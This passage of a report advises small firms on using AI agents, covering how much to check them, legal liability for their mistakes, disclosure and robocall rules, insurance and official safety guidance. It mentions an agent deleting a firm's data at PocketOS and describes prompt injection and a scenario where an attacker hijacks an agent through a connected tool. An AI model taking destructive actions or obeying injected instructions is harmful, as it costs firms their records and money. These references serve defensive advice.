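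The share of errors caught matters as much as the other terms. If the owner caught only 13.6% of the errors in her quotes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, each check would save $3.26 and cost $4.50. She would then do better to check each draft properly, for example against a list of what a heater job always needs, than to stop checking.

### Where the sums mislead

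Averages are a poor guide to rare, large losses. Suppose the agent could send a $60,000 payment to the wrong account, and the owner guesses that the chance is 1 in 20,000 per payment. A check that catches 80% of such errors saves $2.40 on average, less than its $4.50 cost, so the formula tells her to skip it. But losing $60,000 could close a three-person firm, and the time saved by skipping checks would not make up for that. She also has no evidence for her guess, since she would need 60,000 clean payments to show a rate below 1 in 20,000. An owner should use the formula only for losses the firm could absorb, and approve anything larger herself regardless of the result.

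Errors that repeat for the same supplier distort both calculations. An agent that codes a car park's receipts by copying the last one will get them all right or all wrong. If 300 clean transactions come from 12 suppliers, they may be worth little more than 12 separate pieces of evidence, which makes the upper limit 25% (3/12) rather than 1% (3/300). A weekly $5 error also costs $260 over a year if nobody finds it, so checking the first receipt from a new car park saves about $4.16 (2% × $260 × 0.8), or eight times what the check costs. The bookkeeper should check the first payment to every new supplier, even if she approves the rest without looking.

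Software updates make an agent's past record a poor guide to its future work. The maker may replace the model under the same product name, and 300 clean quotes from the old model don't show that the new one is reliable. Users' corrections can also change an agent's behaviour. Ramp and Xero both advertise software that learns from users' edits, which should help on average but might spread one mistaken correction across many later entries.

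After each update, the agent can repeat the 400 transactions saved from the parallel run, and a partner can read only those where its answer has changed. This takes less work than throwing away the agent's whole record, which would be too strict because a new model is usually better than the old one. A practice that repeats this check every time will soon have a better idea of how much updates matter than it could get from any vendor's release notes.

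### Moving up and stepping back

A task is ready for the next stage when its error rate, measured on a random sample, is low enough that checking costs more than it saves. The firm must also be able to absorb the worst mistake the new stage allows. The owner should move one task at a time and write down the date of each move, so that if complaints begin in March she can see what changed in February.

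An owner should be quicker to reduce an agent's autonomy than to increase it. Waiting too long to reduce it may lose the business a customer, while doing so unnecessarily adds a few hours of checking.

| What happens | What the owner does |
|---|---|
| The agent sends an outsider a wrong price, promise or payment | Returns that task to draft only until she knows the cause |
| A random sample of 40 items contains two errors, and she had accepted 1% | Returns that task one stage |
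| The software or its approval settings change | Approves each item until the agent has repeated the saved set |
| The work changes, with a new client, price list or tax rule | Approves each item that the change affects |
| The reviewer misses half of the planted errors | Stops counting the recent clean record as evidence |

The threshold of two errors in 40 is a compromise. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would make two or more errors in 40 about 6% of the time, so the owner will sometimes step back for no reason. If she waited for three, she would have fewer false alarms but take longer to notice a real decline.

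### The case for moving faster

Checking everything can use up most of the time an agent saves. If the bookkeeper codes a transaction by hand in 40 seconds, the shop's 400 transactions take her nearly four and a half hours. Properly checking the agent's coding at 30 seconds each takes three hours and twenty minutes, so she saves about an hour but has a subscription to pay for. If she checks only the 40 transactions with low confidence scores and 40 others chosen at random, she needs 40 minutes.

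Approval also causes delay. A customer whose heater fails at nine in the evening may have booked another plumber by the time the owner approves a reply the next morning. Quick approval, however, may involve little checking. Xero quotes a bookkeeper who did 300 transactions in about five minutes, or about one second each, which is too fast to have looked at many receipts. She then immediately moved all her clients over.

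This argument is strong for receipts and bookings, but not for quotes. Suppose an owner writes 20 quotes a month by hand, and each takes half an hour, for a total of ten hours. Reading the agent's drafts at three minutes each takes one hour, so she saves nine hours a month while still approving every quote. An owner under pressure to trust the agent more should first work out how much time her checks take.

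### Actions to keep in human hands

*Most Small Businesses Are Using AI*, an opinion article in Entrepreneur, divides work into three zones. AI leads on low-risk internal tasks. It drafts anything that will go outside the business, and a person approves the draft. People make the final decisions on matters such as hiring, pricing strategy, upset customers and legal or financial commitments. The article's main reason is that customers blame the business for a mistake, even when software made it.

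The last zone is too wide if taken literally. A confirmed visit at a fixed call-out charge is a financial commitment, but the plumbing firm can reasonably let the agent confirm hundreds of such visits. The risk of blame isn't enough to put a task in that zone either, because customers will also blame the firm for a tired owner's mistakes.

A better reason to leave some actions to a person permanently is that staged trust cannot work for them. A firm that hires one person a year would need 300 years of good decisions to show an error rate below 1%. The same problem applies to settling a serious complaint, signing a lease or changing the firm's prices. These decisions are rare, differ each time and are expensive to undo, so the agent never builds up a record that would justify letting it make them alone.

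A firm can also reserve an action for a person because of what it means to customers. Ochman describes a husband and wife in New Jersey who automated everything from proposal to contract at their branding agency but still press "send" themselves on every email to a prospective client.

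## Who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake?

A firm is generally responsible for what its agent tells customers and does in its name. If a customer receives a wrong price by email, for most legal purposes it makes no difference whether the owner or her agent sent it, and the customer usually can't tell. The firm may recover part of a loss from the vendor or an insurer, but vendors cap what they will pay, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage.

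### The airline and its chatbot

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought the flights, applied within days and spent months asking for the refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

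Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. It also pointed to the correct rule on the linked page and to its contract terms. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the first argument "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He saw no reason a customer should check one part of a website against another. The contract defence failed because Air Canada never filed those terms.

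Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which means that a business carelessly gave a customer wrong information and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (People make slips too. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a loss of $670.88, so two errors of addition cost Moffatt $20.)

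The Air Canada decision carries limited weight. *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*, by the law firm Lerners, notes that the tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, and Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court. Air Canada also gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't settle whether a firm would be liable if it could prove it had tested its agent carefully.

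Utah has written a similar principle into law. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), amended in 2026, a business that breaks one of the consumer laws enforced by the state's consumer protection division cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. For example, if a plumber's telephone agent invents a discount and this breaks one of those laws, the plumber cannot use the fact that the AI said it as a defence.

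### Does a wrong quote bind the firm?

Suppose the plumbing firm's agent confuses markup with margin and quotes $2,600 for the water heater instead of $2,857. The customer accepts by email that evening, and the owner notices the error two days later.

A fixed price for a defined job is normally an offer, and the customer's acceptance makes it a contract. If the owner had noticed the mistake before the customer accepted, she could usually have withdrawn the quote by telling the customer. An estimate commits the firm to less if its wording makes clear that the price may change, for example after a site visit.

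A contract can form even when no person acts for the firm. Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), an electronic agent can form a contract with an individual, and two electronic agents can form one even if nobody knew what they were agreeing to.

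The Act leaves the contents of the contract to ordinary law, as Ohio's version, reproduced by the legal research site Trellis, states explicitly. A commentary in the Alaska Legislature's files also stresses that the Act is not a general contracting statute. The Act does let an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with a firm's electronic agent, such as ordering 11 taps instead of one when the program offered no chance to correct the number. The firm has no matching right when its own agent makes an error, so it must rely on the general law of mistake.

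American courts may let one party out of a contract over its own mistake if the mistake is about something basic and materially affects the bargain. In addition, either the other party must have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable (grossly unfair). A party that took the risk of the mistake gets no relief.

The $2,600 quote would probably fail this test. It is only 9% below the right price, so the customer had no reason to suspect an error, and the firm still makes $600 on the job. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), by contrast, the California Supreme Court let a car dealer cancel the sale of a used Jaguar that a newspaper had advertised at $25,995 instead of $37,995. The price was 32% too low, and the dealer would have lost thousands of dollars. The newspaper made the error and the dealer failed to catch it, much as an owner might miss her agent's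 mistake.

| Price the customer accepts | What went wrong | Likely result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| $2,857, though the job now costs $2,130 | The price book was out of date | The firm honours it, because it misjudged its own costs |
| $2,600 | The agent used a markup instead of a margin | The firm honours it |
| $1,857 | The agent got the first digit wrong | Uncertain; the firm would lose $143, and other quotes may have alerted the customer |
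| $285.70 | The agent misplaced the decimal point | The firm can probably cancel, because the customer should have noticed |

These are predictions, and the law differs between states. It is unclear whether an owner who lets an agent send quotes unread, knowing that it sometimes makes mistakes, has accepted the risk of those mistakes. If she approved the quote herself, it is her quote, and the agent's part in drafting it hardly matters.

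Customers may soon have agents too, which makes it harder to decide who "should have noticed". The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, and upheld the trades because he had not known of or planned for such a mistake. That approach suits a program with fixed rules, but it would be harder to apply to a language model whose developer doesn't know about the plumbing firm using it.

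In Britain, under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service generally becomes a term of the contract if she takes it into account when deciding to buy. An agent's promise that the price includes disposal of the old tank could therefore bind the firm even if the written quote omits it. English law on mistake helps the trader mainly when the customer knew that the price was wrong. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, even if the business didn't intend to mislead. An Australian plumber who quoted $2,600 and then billed $2,857 could face a complaint on that ground as well as a contract dispute.

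An owner can reduce the risk by stating on the quote itself when the price expires and that the firm will confirm it after inspecting the site. A disclaimer elsewhere on the website is weaker protection because the customer may never see it. For a difference of $257, honouring the quote is also likely to cost less than disputing it, even without a lawyer.

### Calls by an AI voice

American rules on automated calls treat an agent that makes calls differently from one that answers them. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, confirmed that AI-generated voices are artificial in this sense, even if the software can converse like a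 live employee. In a proposed rule with the same title later that year, the FCC explained that the Act doesn't cover technology that answers incoming calls.

| What the plumbing firm's agent does | Consent needed under the FCC's rules | What the call must include |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a missed call | None | Nothing under these rules |
| Phones to confirm Thursday's visit | The customer's prior consent | The firm's name at the start |
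| Phones to chase an unanswered quote | Prior written consent, if the call counts as telemarketing | The firm's name and a way to opt out |

There are exceptions, including one for emergencies. The third call probably counts as telemarketing, because it is meant to sell something. A customer who gives her number while booking a visit has good reason to expect a call about that visit, but not necessarily a series of sales calls. The firm can collect written consent with a tick box on its enquiry form and keep the record. The Act lets people sue for $500 per unlawful call, and courts can triple that for deliberate violations. An agent that called 40 past enquirers once each without consent could cost the firm $20,000.

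The FCC's ruling still stands, but since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, federal trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. Orrick (2026), a law firm, describes a court that refused to defer to the FCC on whether certain protections extend to text messages. A court could likewise reject the FCC's view of AI voices, although the FCC cites a federal appeals court that had already said that artificial voices include those produced by AI. A firm would be unwise to count on a court rejecting the FCC's view. In October, the Associated Press' *FCC Considers Allows Political Robocalls Before Midterms, Including AI-Created* (2026) still described prior consent as the general rule for robocalls to mobile phones.

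The rules on opt-outs are also changing. From 25 November 2026, a business may treat an opt-out from one kind of informational call as covering only that kind, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *FCC Modifies Revocation Request Rules For Informational Robocalls* (2026). A customer who stops payment reminders could then still get automated calls about appointments. The business may also name a single way to opt out, such as a keypress or a set word in a text, if it discloses this clearly. An owner should test that the agent obeys the method she picks.

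### Telling callers that they are speaking to an AI

In 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose an AI voice at the start of each call. The proposal does not bind callers, and *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, lists no such federal rule. It does explain that the general federal ban on deceiving consumers can require disclosure when customers don't expect AI and its use would affect what they do.

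State laws go further, and several apply to incoming calls. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) covers speech as well as text. If a reasonable consumer might think she is dealing with a person, the business must tell her clearly that she isn't. The law firm Wiley points out in *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* that the Maine law doesn't specify when or how often the business must do this.

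In Utah, an ordinary business must answer truthfully when a customer clearly asks whether she is dealing with an AI. People in licensed occupations must disclose the AI at the start of high-risk interactions, which include collecting financial data and giving financial advice, even if the client doesn't ask. This rule would probably cover an accountant's intake agent that requests bank statements, but probably not a plumber's agent that asks about a leak. Knobbe Martens' *Utah SB 226 Compliance Chart* (2025) reaches the same view about a contractor whose AI program helps a client choose window shades. The fine can reach $2,500 per violation, but a business is safe from enforcement if its AI clearly identifies itself as an AI at the start and throughout the interaction.

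California's rules are narrow. According to DLA Piper, the state's bot law applies only when a business intends to mislead people about the bot's identity in order to deceive them in a transaction. A separate law, which Orrick's *US AI Law Tracker* dates from January 2025, requires callers who use automatic dialling devices to disclose when a prerecorded message uses an AI voice.

A greeting such as "I'm the firm's AI assistant" would satisfy most of these rules, so a firm doesn't need to learn each state's wording. For Utah's safe harbour, the agent should repeat the disclosure during the call. Some callers will hang up, as people said in the consumer survey, but a caller who feels tricked may be harder to win back.

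### Accountants answer for what they sign

An accountant who signs a tax return can't pass responsibility for it to the software. In the United States, a paid preparer who takes an unreasonable position that understates the client's tax can owe a penalty of $1,000 or half the fee for the return, whichever is greater. For wilful or reckless conduct, the penalty rises to $5,000 or three-quarters of the fee. A preparer may rely on a client's information in good faith but has to ask further questions when it looks wrong or incomplete. If an agent codes the shopkeeper's bathroom tiles as repairs to the shop, blaming the software doesn't explain why nobody asked about a $240 payment with no receipt.

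The position is similar in Britain and Australia. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025 that keeps responsibility for the audit with the firm and the partner who signs. The guidance doesn't apply to ordinary bookkeeping, but ICAEW members have to meet its code of ethics on competence and confidentiality whatever software they use. In Australia, the Tax Practitioners Board enforces a statutory code that requires registered tax and business activity statement agents to provide a competent service and take reasonable care to establish a client's circumstances. An AI agent can gather the facts, but the registered practitioner has to be satisfied with them.

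Confidentiality causes more trouble in daily use, because pasting a client's records into an AI service discloses them to the company that runs it.

Section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code makes it a crime for a tax preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose tax return information, or to use it for anything other than preparing the return, without consent or an exception. The preparer can be fined up to $1,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. A separate civil penalty of $250 per disclosure applies even if the disclosure was neither knowing nor reckless. The law covers almost everything a client provides for the return, which can include the shop's ledger if the practice also prepares the shopkeeper's taxes.

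One exception lets a preparer share the information with another preparer in the United States, and the regulations treat some providers of tax software as preparers. The exception doesn't cover help that involves interpreting or applying the law to the client's tax. An AI feature in a tax program that copies figures from a receipt into a form may therefore fit. Asking a general chatbot whether the shop's new pump is a repair or equipment fits much less well, because the answer applies tax law to the client's facts. It isn't settled how the exception applies to AI, so written consent is safer. The client must sign it before the disclosure, and it must name the recipient and the purpose. The Internal Revenue Service prescribes wording for individual returns, and disclosure to a company outside the United States needs separate consent.

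The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) **Safeguards Rule** requires financial businesses other than banks, including tax preparers, to protect customer information. A practice must put someone in charge of security, encrypt the information, use multi-factor authentication and control access. It must also choose service providers that can protect the information, bind them by contract to do so and reassess them periodically. Practices with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of the paperwork, such as a written risk assessment, but not from these duties. Since May 2024, practices have had to report a breach of unencrypted information about 500 or more consumers to the FTC within 30 days of discovering it.

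The Safeguards Rule protects people who use financial services for personal or family purposes, so it covers a shopkeeper's own tax return but not the shop's supplier bills. An accounting practice would gain little by keeping separate systems for the two, because it owes the shop confidentiality anyway.

| Rule | Records it covers | Before pasting them into an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Section 7216 (US) | Information supplied for a tax return | Get signed consent, or have an adviser confirm that an exception applies |
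| Safeguards Rule (US) | Personal information about individual customers | Use a service that the practice has vetted and has a contract with |
| American Institute of CPAs' code | Its members' confidential client information | Have a confidentiality agreement with the vendor, or the client's consent |
| UK data protection law | Information about living people, including a client's staff | Have a lawful reason and a data-processing contract, and check where the data goes |
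| Tax Practitioners Board's code (Australia) | Information about a client's affairs | Get the client's permission, for example in the engagement letter |

An employee's free chatbot account is likely to fail most of these tests, because the practice has no contract with the vendor and can't control the settings. Even with the client's name deleted, a payroll list with job titles, home towns and salaries can identify everyone in a three-person firm. A bookkeeper who only needs help writing a spreadsheet formula can paste invented figures instead, without disclosing any client data.

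### What the vendor pays for

If an agent's mistake costs the firm money, the vendor's terms usually limit what the firm can claim. The caps below apply to American customers, and vendors revise their terms often, so an owner should read the version she accepted.

| Product | Cap on the vendor's liability |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual plans (terms of December 2024) | The greater of $100 and the fees paid in the previous 12 months |
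| Claude, commercial terms (2025) | The fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| QuickBooks (Intuit's general terms) | The fees paid in the 12 months before the claim |

Suppose the bookkeeping practice uses a $20-a-month plan with the first of these caps, and the agent helps a thief divert the $6,200 the shop owes its wholesaler. The practice could recover at most $240 from the vendor, and only if it first proved the vendor liable. It would be unlikely to prove this, because vendors commonly provide such software "as is" and make the customer responsible for checking the output. Many terms also exclude lost profits, which are most of what a plumber loses when her agent underprices jobs.

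A cap on liability isn't always enforceable. British law lets a business challenge a limit in a supplier's standard terms as unreasonable, and Australia's ban on unfair terms in standard contracts protects many small businesses. American courts are more inclined to enforce caps between businesses. A vendor's promise to "indemnify" customers usually covers claims by outsiders, often over copyright, and not a customer's own loss from a wrong account number.

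A three-person firm can't renegotiate Intuit's terms, but it may have more success with a small company that installs call-answering agents. The owner could ask for a higher cap on the company's liability for leaks of customer data, or a refund for calls the agent mishandled. If the company refuses, she will at least have a clearer idea of how much of the risk is hers.

### Insurance

Several kinds of business insurance might cover an agent's mistake, depending on the loss. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, such as a flood after a plumber fits a valve badly. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays for clients' losses from negligent work. Crime or cyber insurance usually covers theft by email. None of these is likely to cover the $257 lost on the heater quote, because it is an ordinary business loss.

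Insurers have begun to exclude AI from the first two. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI, while a narrower one removes only advertising and similar claims. Because the exclusions are optional, a plumber's policy may or may not include one. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced a broader exclusion, which it called "absolute", for several professional and management policies. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

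Suppose a caller tells the plumbing firm's agent about a funny smell near the boiler, and the agent books a visit for Thursday instead of transferring the call. If someone is hurt that night, the insurer could refuse to pay under the broad exclusion because generative AI handled the call, even though plumbers buy general liability insurance for this kind of injury.

An owner should put these questions to her broker before the agent takes its first call, and again at each renewal:

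- Does any of my policies exclude or limit claims that involve AI? If so, what is the number of the form, and can I pay to remove it?
- Does the exclusion apply to AI features inside my scheduling or accounting program, including those I never chose to turn on?
- Does my professional policy cover work that an agent completed without anyone reviewing it?
- If the agent helps to pay a thief, which policy responds, up to what amount, and must I have telephoned the supplier first?
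- Do I have to tell the insurer that I use an agent, or that I have changed what it may do alone?

The last one matters because an insurer may dispute a claim if the firm gave a wrong answer about AI on its application. The owner should ask for the answers by email and keep them with the policy, since a broker's reassurance by phone will be hard to prove two years later.

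## What safety guidance can a non-technical owner use?

Several official bodies and trade associations have written short AI guides for small firms, but most focus on chatbots and leaked data and barely cover software that books visits or pays bills. Security agencies have written fuller guidance on agents, mainly for large organisations. An owner without technical staff can take a few lines from each and fit them on one page.

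### Guides for small firms

*Artificial intelligence for small business* is the most thorough guide, at 11 pages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote it with its New Zealand counterpart, NCSC-NZ, which released it on 14 January (NCSC-NZ, 2026).

The guide covers data leaks, unreliable or manipulated answers, and weaknesses in a vendor's systems. Its examples are a contractor who uploaded people's health records to an AI system, a lawyer who cited invented cases in a filing, and an education business that hackers entered through a flaw it hadn't patched. No AI system acted on its own in any of these examples, and the last may not have involved AI at all.

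The guide ends with a checklist of nine statements for owners. Four are about data: what the owner can safely share, what the tool collects and where it is stored, who owns the data, and whether the vendor trains models on it. Others include knowing how to check the tool's output and what to do after an incident. None covers what the tool may do in other programs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes prompt injection as a way to get "sensitive, wrong or unsafe answers" from an AI system. That description fits a chatbot, but an agent that reads a hidden instruction could also take an action, such as sending an email.

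The Australian Cyber Security Centre's later guide for small firms, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, covers criminals who use AI to attack a firm. An owner could easily mistake it for advice about her own agent.

American guides are shorter. The US Small Business Administration (SBA) advises owners to start small, test free or cheap tools, keep sensitive data out of them and have another person review the output, though a sole bookkeeper has no one else to do that review. The SBA's page is on its legacy website, and two of its statements could mislead an owner. The first is that no federal or state law requires a business to disclose its use of AI, which is no longer true in Maine or Utah. The second is that the makers of software she has bought are responsible for that software's use of AI. Her firm is still responsible for what its agent promises customers.

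*Using AI for Your Small Business* (2026), from the small-business trade association NFIB, ends with six practices. They include reviewing all AI-generated content, telling customers and employees about AI that affects them, and getting professional advice before using AI for hiring, financial decisions or compliance.

The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *AI Best Practices for Small Businesses* takes five minutes to read and focuses on a written policy. The policy lists the information staff must never enter into public AI tools, and can also list the tools they may use. Some of the advice assumes the firm has its own programmers, but most of it needs no technical knowledge.

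Among these five sources, only Anthropic's small-business tutorial deals mainly with an agent that acts. In its payroll example, Claude forecasts 30 days of cash, ranks overdue customers by payment history, and drafts a reminder for each. The owner decides whether to chase anyone, then edits and approves each reminder. As a vendor's tutorial, it explains the approval steps but not what to do when they fail.

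In the table, a dash means that the guide has no advice on the point.

| | Australian Cyber Security Centre | SBA | NFIB | National Cybersecurity Alliance | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 pages | One web page | One web page | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Knowledge assumed | Some security terms, with a glossary | None | None | Little, apart from the advice to programmers | How to install and connect the product |
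| Agents that act | No; the worked example is a chatbot | Barely; mentions a chatbot that takes orders | No | No | Yes |
| Access | Limit it by role | – | – | List the approved tools | Claude sees what the user's account sees |
| Approval | A person takes part in high-stakes decisions | A person checks all AI messages | A person reviews all AI content | A person checks before anything leaves the firm | The owner approves before anything sends, posts or pays |
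| Backups | – | – | – | – | – |
| Client data | Remove personal details; decide what staff can't upload | Keep sensitive data out | Keep confidential data out of public tools | Put the limits in a written policy | The vendor promises not to train on it |
| Payments | – | – | Take advice before using AI for financial decisions | – | The owner approves them |
| Record-keeping | Watch for unusual behaviour | – | – | – | The weekly brief names the programs it drew on |
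| Incident response | Know the process and whom to tell | – | – | – | – |
| When to widen an agent's freedom | – | Start small | – | – | – |

### What the guides leave out

None of the five mentions backups, perhaps because they were written with chatbots in mind, and a chatbot cannot delete a ledger. This is the most serious omission for an agent with write access, as the deletion at PocketOS showed. Only the Australian guide covers what to do after an incident, and only Anthropic's tutorial requires a person's approval before an agent pays anyone.

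All five want a person to check the AI's work, but they give little help with how. "Review all AI-generated content" is good advice for a firm that writes two newsletters a month, but not for one whose telephone agent answers calls at night, and a person told to review 400 transactions may approve them without reading them. The Australian centre comes closest to a workable rule. It advises reviewing critical tasks as they happen and others at scheduled times, though the owner still has to decide which tasks are critical.

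Advice on client data also changes when the software takes actions instead of only drafting text. *Protecting Your Data*, from the small-business development centre SBTDC, suggests asking a chatbot for an email to "a consulting client" instead of naming Susan Lee at ABC Consulting. This protects her and has no downside. But an agent that books a plumber's visit needs the customer's real name and address, and an agent that reconciles the shop's bank account needs the real payments. For those tasks, the owner has to rely on limiting what the agent can access and on the vendor's contract.

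### Guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guide by six security agencies, is the main official guidance. It is more than 25 pages long and is written for people who manage computer systems.

The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. The first rule makes more sense as advice on where to begin. Taken literally, it would keep a bookkeeping practice from using an agent on any client's books, and it would rule out the plumbing firm's call-answering agent, which records where people live and when they will be out. The law firm A&O Shearman summarises the guide as recommending gradual deployment, starting with lower-risk tasks. The plumbing firm could begin with a list of unanswered quotes and leave supplier bills until later.

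One of the guide's invented scenarios could happen in a small office. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to money, email and contracts. Nobody reviews those permissions after the first day. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The activity log looks normal because every action is recorded under the agent's name.

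For the plumbing firm, the minor tool might be a free calendar add-on. An owner can't inspect the add-on's security, but she can check what the agent is allowed to do each time she connects a new tool. She can also ask whether the job needs an agent. The agencies suggest considering simpler fixes for repetitive work, such as dropping a process that has little value.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published shorter advice. New Business reprinted a post in which it summarises the six-agency guide for people who design, deploy or operate agents. ICAEW describes another of the centre's posts as meant for small as well as large organisations. Much of the advice needs no technical skill:

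- Decide who is responsible for the agent before connecting it to real systems or data, and make sure that person can intervene, as Greenberg reports on the technology site Digit.
- Ask how somebody could misuse or manipulate the agent, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists under the name of threat-modelling. The plumbing firm's owner could spend ten minutes writing down what a stranger could get her agent to do by phone or email.
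- Keep a log that shows which person or system took each action, and be able to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

The centre also recommends confining an agent to a closed-off part of a computer system (sandboxing) and avoiding passwords and keys that stay valid for a long time. An owner can ask her vendor about both but can't do much about them herself.

The British centre also tells organisations to apply ordinary security measures from the start. Small firms need these measures whether or not they use an agent. ICAEW cites a 2025 British government survey in which half of small businesses had suffered a cyber breach or attack.

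### Where owners get their advice

Few owners are likely to come across a guide by six security agencies. *82% of Small Businesses Now Use AI*, a blog post by the consultancy Appalach AI, reports that 45% of small-business owners rely mainly on industry peers for guidance on AI. The figure seems to come from the SBE Council's survey, which found the same 82% adoption rate, but the post is a weak source for it. The post also gives 45% as the share worried about accuracy, so one of the two numbers may be a mistake.

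*AI in Business* (2025), from ICIC, an American non-profit that supports businesses in poorer urban areas, found nearly the opposite. It reports that owners learn about AI mostly from podcasts, videos, online forums, social media, online courses, webinars, and trial and error. Peers and professional contacts were among their least-used sources, along with books and articles. The two findings may overlap, because an owner who reads a plumbers' forum could count it as an online resource or as advice from peers.

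Much of what owners hear about AI agents probably comes from other users or from people selling something. Another plumber can say whether a call-answering agent annoys customers, but probably hasn't counted how often it writes down the wrong address. A trade association could help more by asking twenty members to count these errors and publishing the results than by issuing another list of principles.

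Many owners want training. In a survey of participants in its own programme, Goldman Sachs found that 73% thought their business would benefit from more training and resources, and 49% of those using AI named a lack of technical expertise as a challenge. It is easy to agree that more training would help, so owners' answers about its length may be more informative. More than 40% of the owners surveyed by the National Cybersecurity Alliance said they most needed sessions of 15 to 30 minutes.

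### The AI for Main Street Act

The AI for Main Street Act would have America's Small Business Development Centers train and advise small firms on AI. These centres already advise owners on finance, planning and technology at no fewer than 900 locations. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 395 votes to 14 on 20 January 2026, according to Fox News' *House passes AI education bill for small businesses in landslide 395-14 vote*.

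Six days later, the Senate referred the bill to its small-business committee, according to The Lobby News' *AI for Main Street Act*. In June, Congress Docket's *AI for Main Street Act* still listed that referral as the last action, so the bill had not become law by then. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have introduced a companion bill, which the software company Salesforce supports, according to Senator Todd Young's office (2026). FedScoop's *Senate bill seeks more AI support for SBA development centers* reports that the companion bill would include training on cybersecurity and data protection. Cantwell's 2024 training bill got through committee but never reached a full Senate vote.

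The House bill provides no extra money, so advisers would have to take time from other work or depend on outside funding. They already receive such funding from Google for an AI coaching programme called AI U. The House passed the AI-WISE Act on the same day. It would have the SBA publish plain guidance and learning modules on an existing website, according to FedScoop's *House passes two AI-focused SBA bills*. For an owner who wants 15 minutes of training, the AI-WISE Act may be the more useful of the two bills if the agency keeps the material up to date.

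### Vendors' training

AI companies have begun offering training without waiting for Congress. In July, OpenAI's *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program* (2026) announced a national training scheme. According to TechInformed, one of its workshops, in Monterey County, California, was meant to teach owners when to use features such as Voice Mode and Data Analysis, and to help them build tools such as a customer FAQ assistant.

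OpenAI went further in November with OpenWorks, which sends AI specialists into small firms in 20 American cities. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pagará hasta USD 8.000 al mes a quienes enseñen ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI pays each specialist up to $8,000 a month to work with local businesses in person for four full days a month and run one workshop. The business pays nothing, chooses one problem for the specialist to help solve, and gets three free months of ChatGPT Business. Owner-run service firms qualify, so the plumbing firm could apply if it were in one of the cities.

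A specialist working with the owner in person could help her more than any of the written guides, for instance by setting up a separate login and testing the backup with her. But OpenAI pays the specialist and wants the firm to subscribe, and it hasn't explained what happens after the free months. An owner who takes part could ask the specialist to spend the last hour showing her what the new tool can access and how to switch it off.

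### Does training change what firms do?

Nobody seems to have tested whether guidance or training makes small firms use agents more safely. The available results come from vendors and are about getting more use out of AI. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT program for small businesses* reports OpenAI's claim that 78% of participants in its earlier training days built a working AI workflow in one day, and that 42% saved more than five hours a week. Neither figure measures safety, since an owner could be counted in both groups even if her agent had full access to her bank account.

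The participants may not have much in common with plumbers either. OpenAI held one such day at five locations in November 2025. About one participant in five came from professional services such as accounting and law, but only one in 20 came from the group that includes repair companies, cleaners and hairdressers (OpenAI, 2025, *Helping 1,000 small businesses build with AI*).

OpenWorks has published four success stories, which nobody has independently checked. A miniatures shop in Fargo built a dashboard for more than a thousand products, and one owner guessed that commissioning it would have cost $50,000. A microgreens grower in Charleston used an OpenAI tool to find restaurants and write to their chefs, and he estimates that his response rate rose from 20% to 75%. Infobae notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether it will judge the programme by any common measure.

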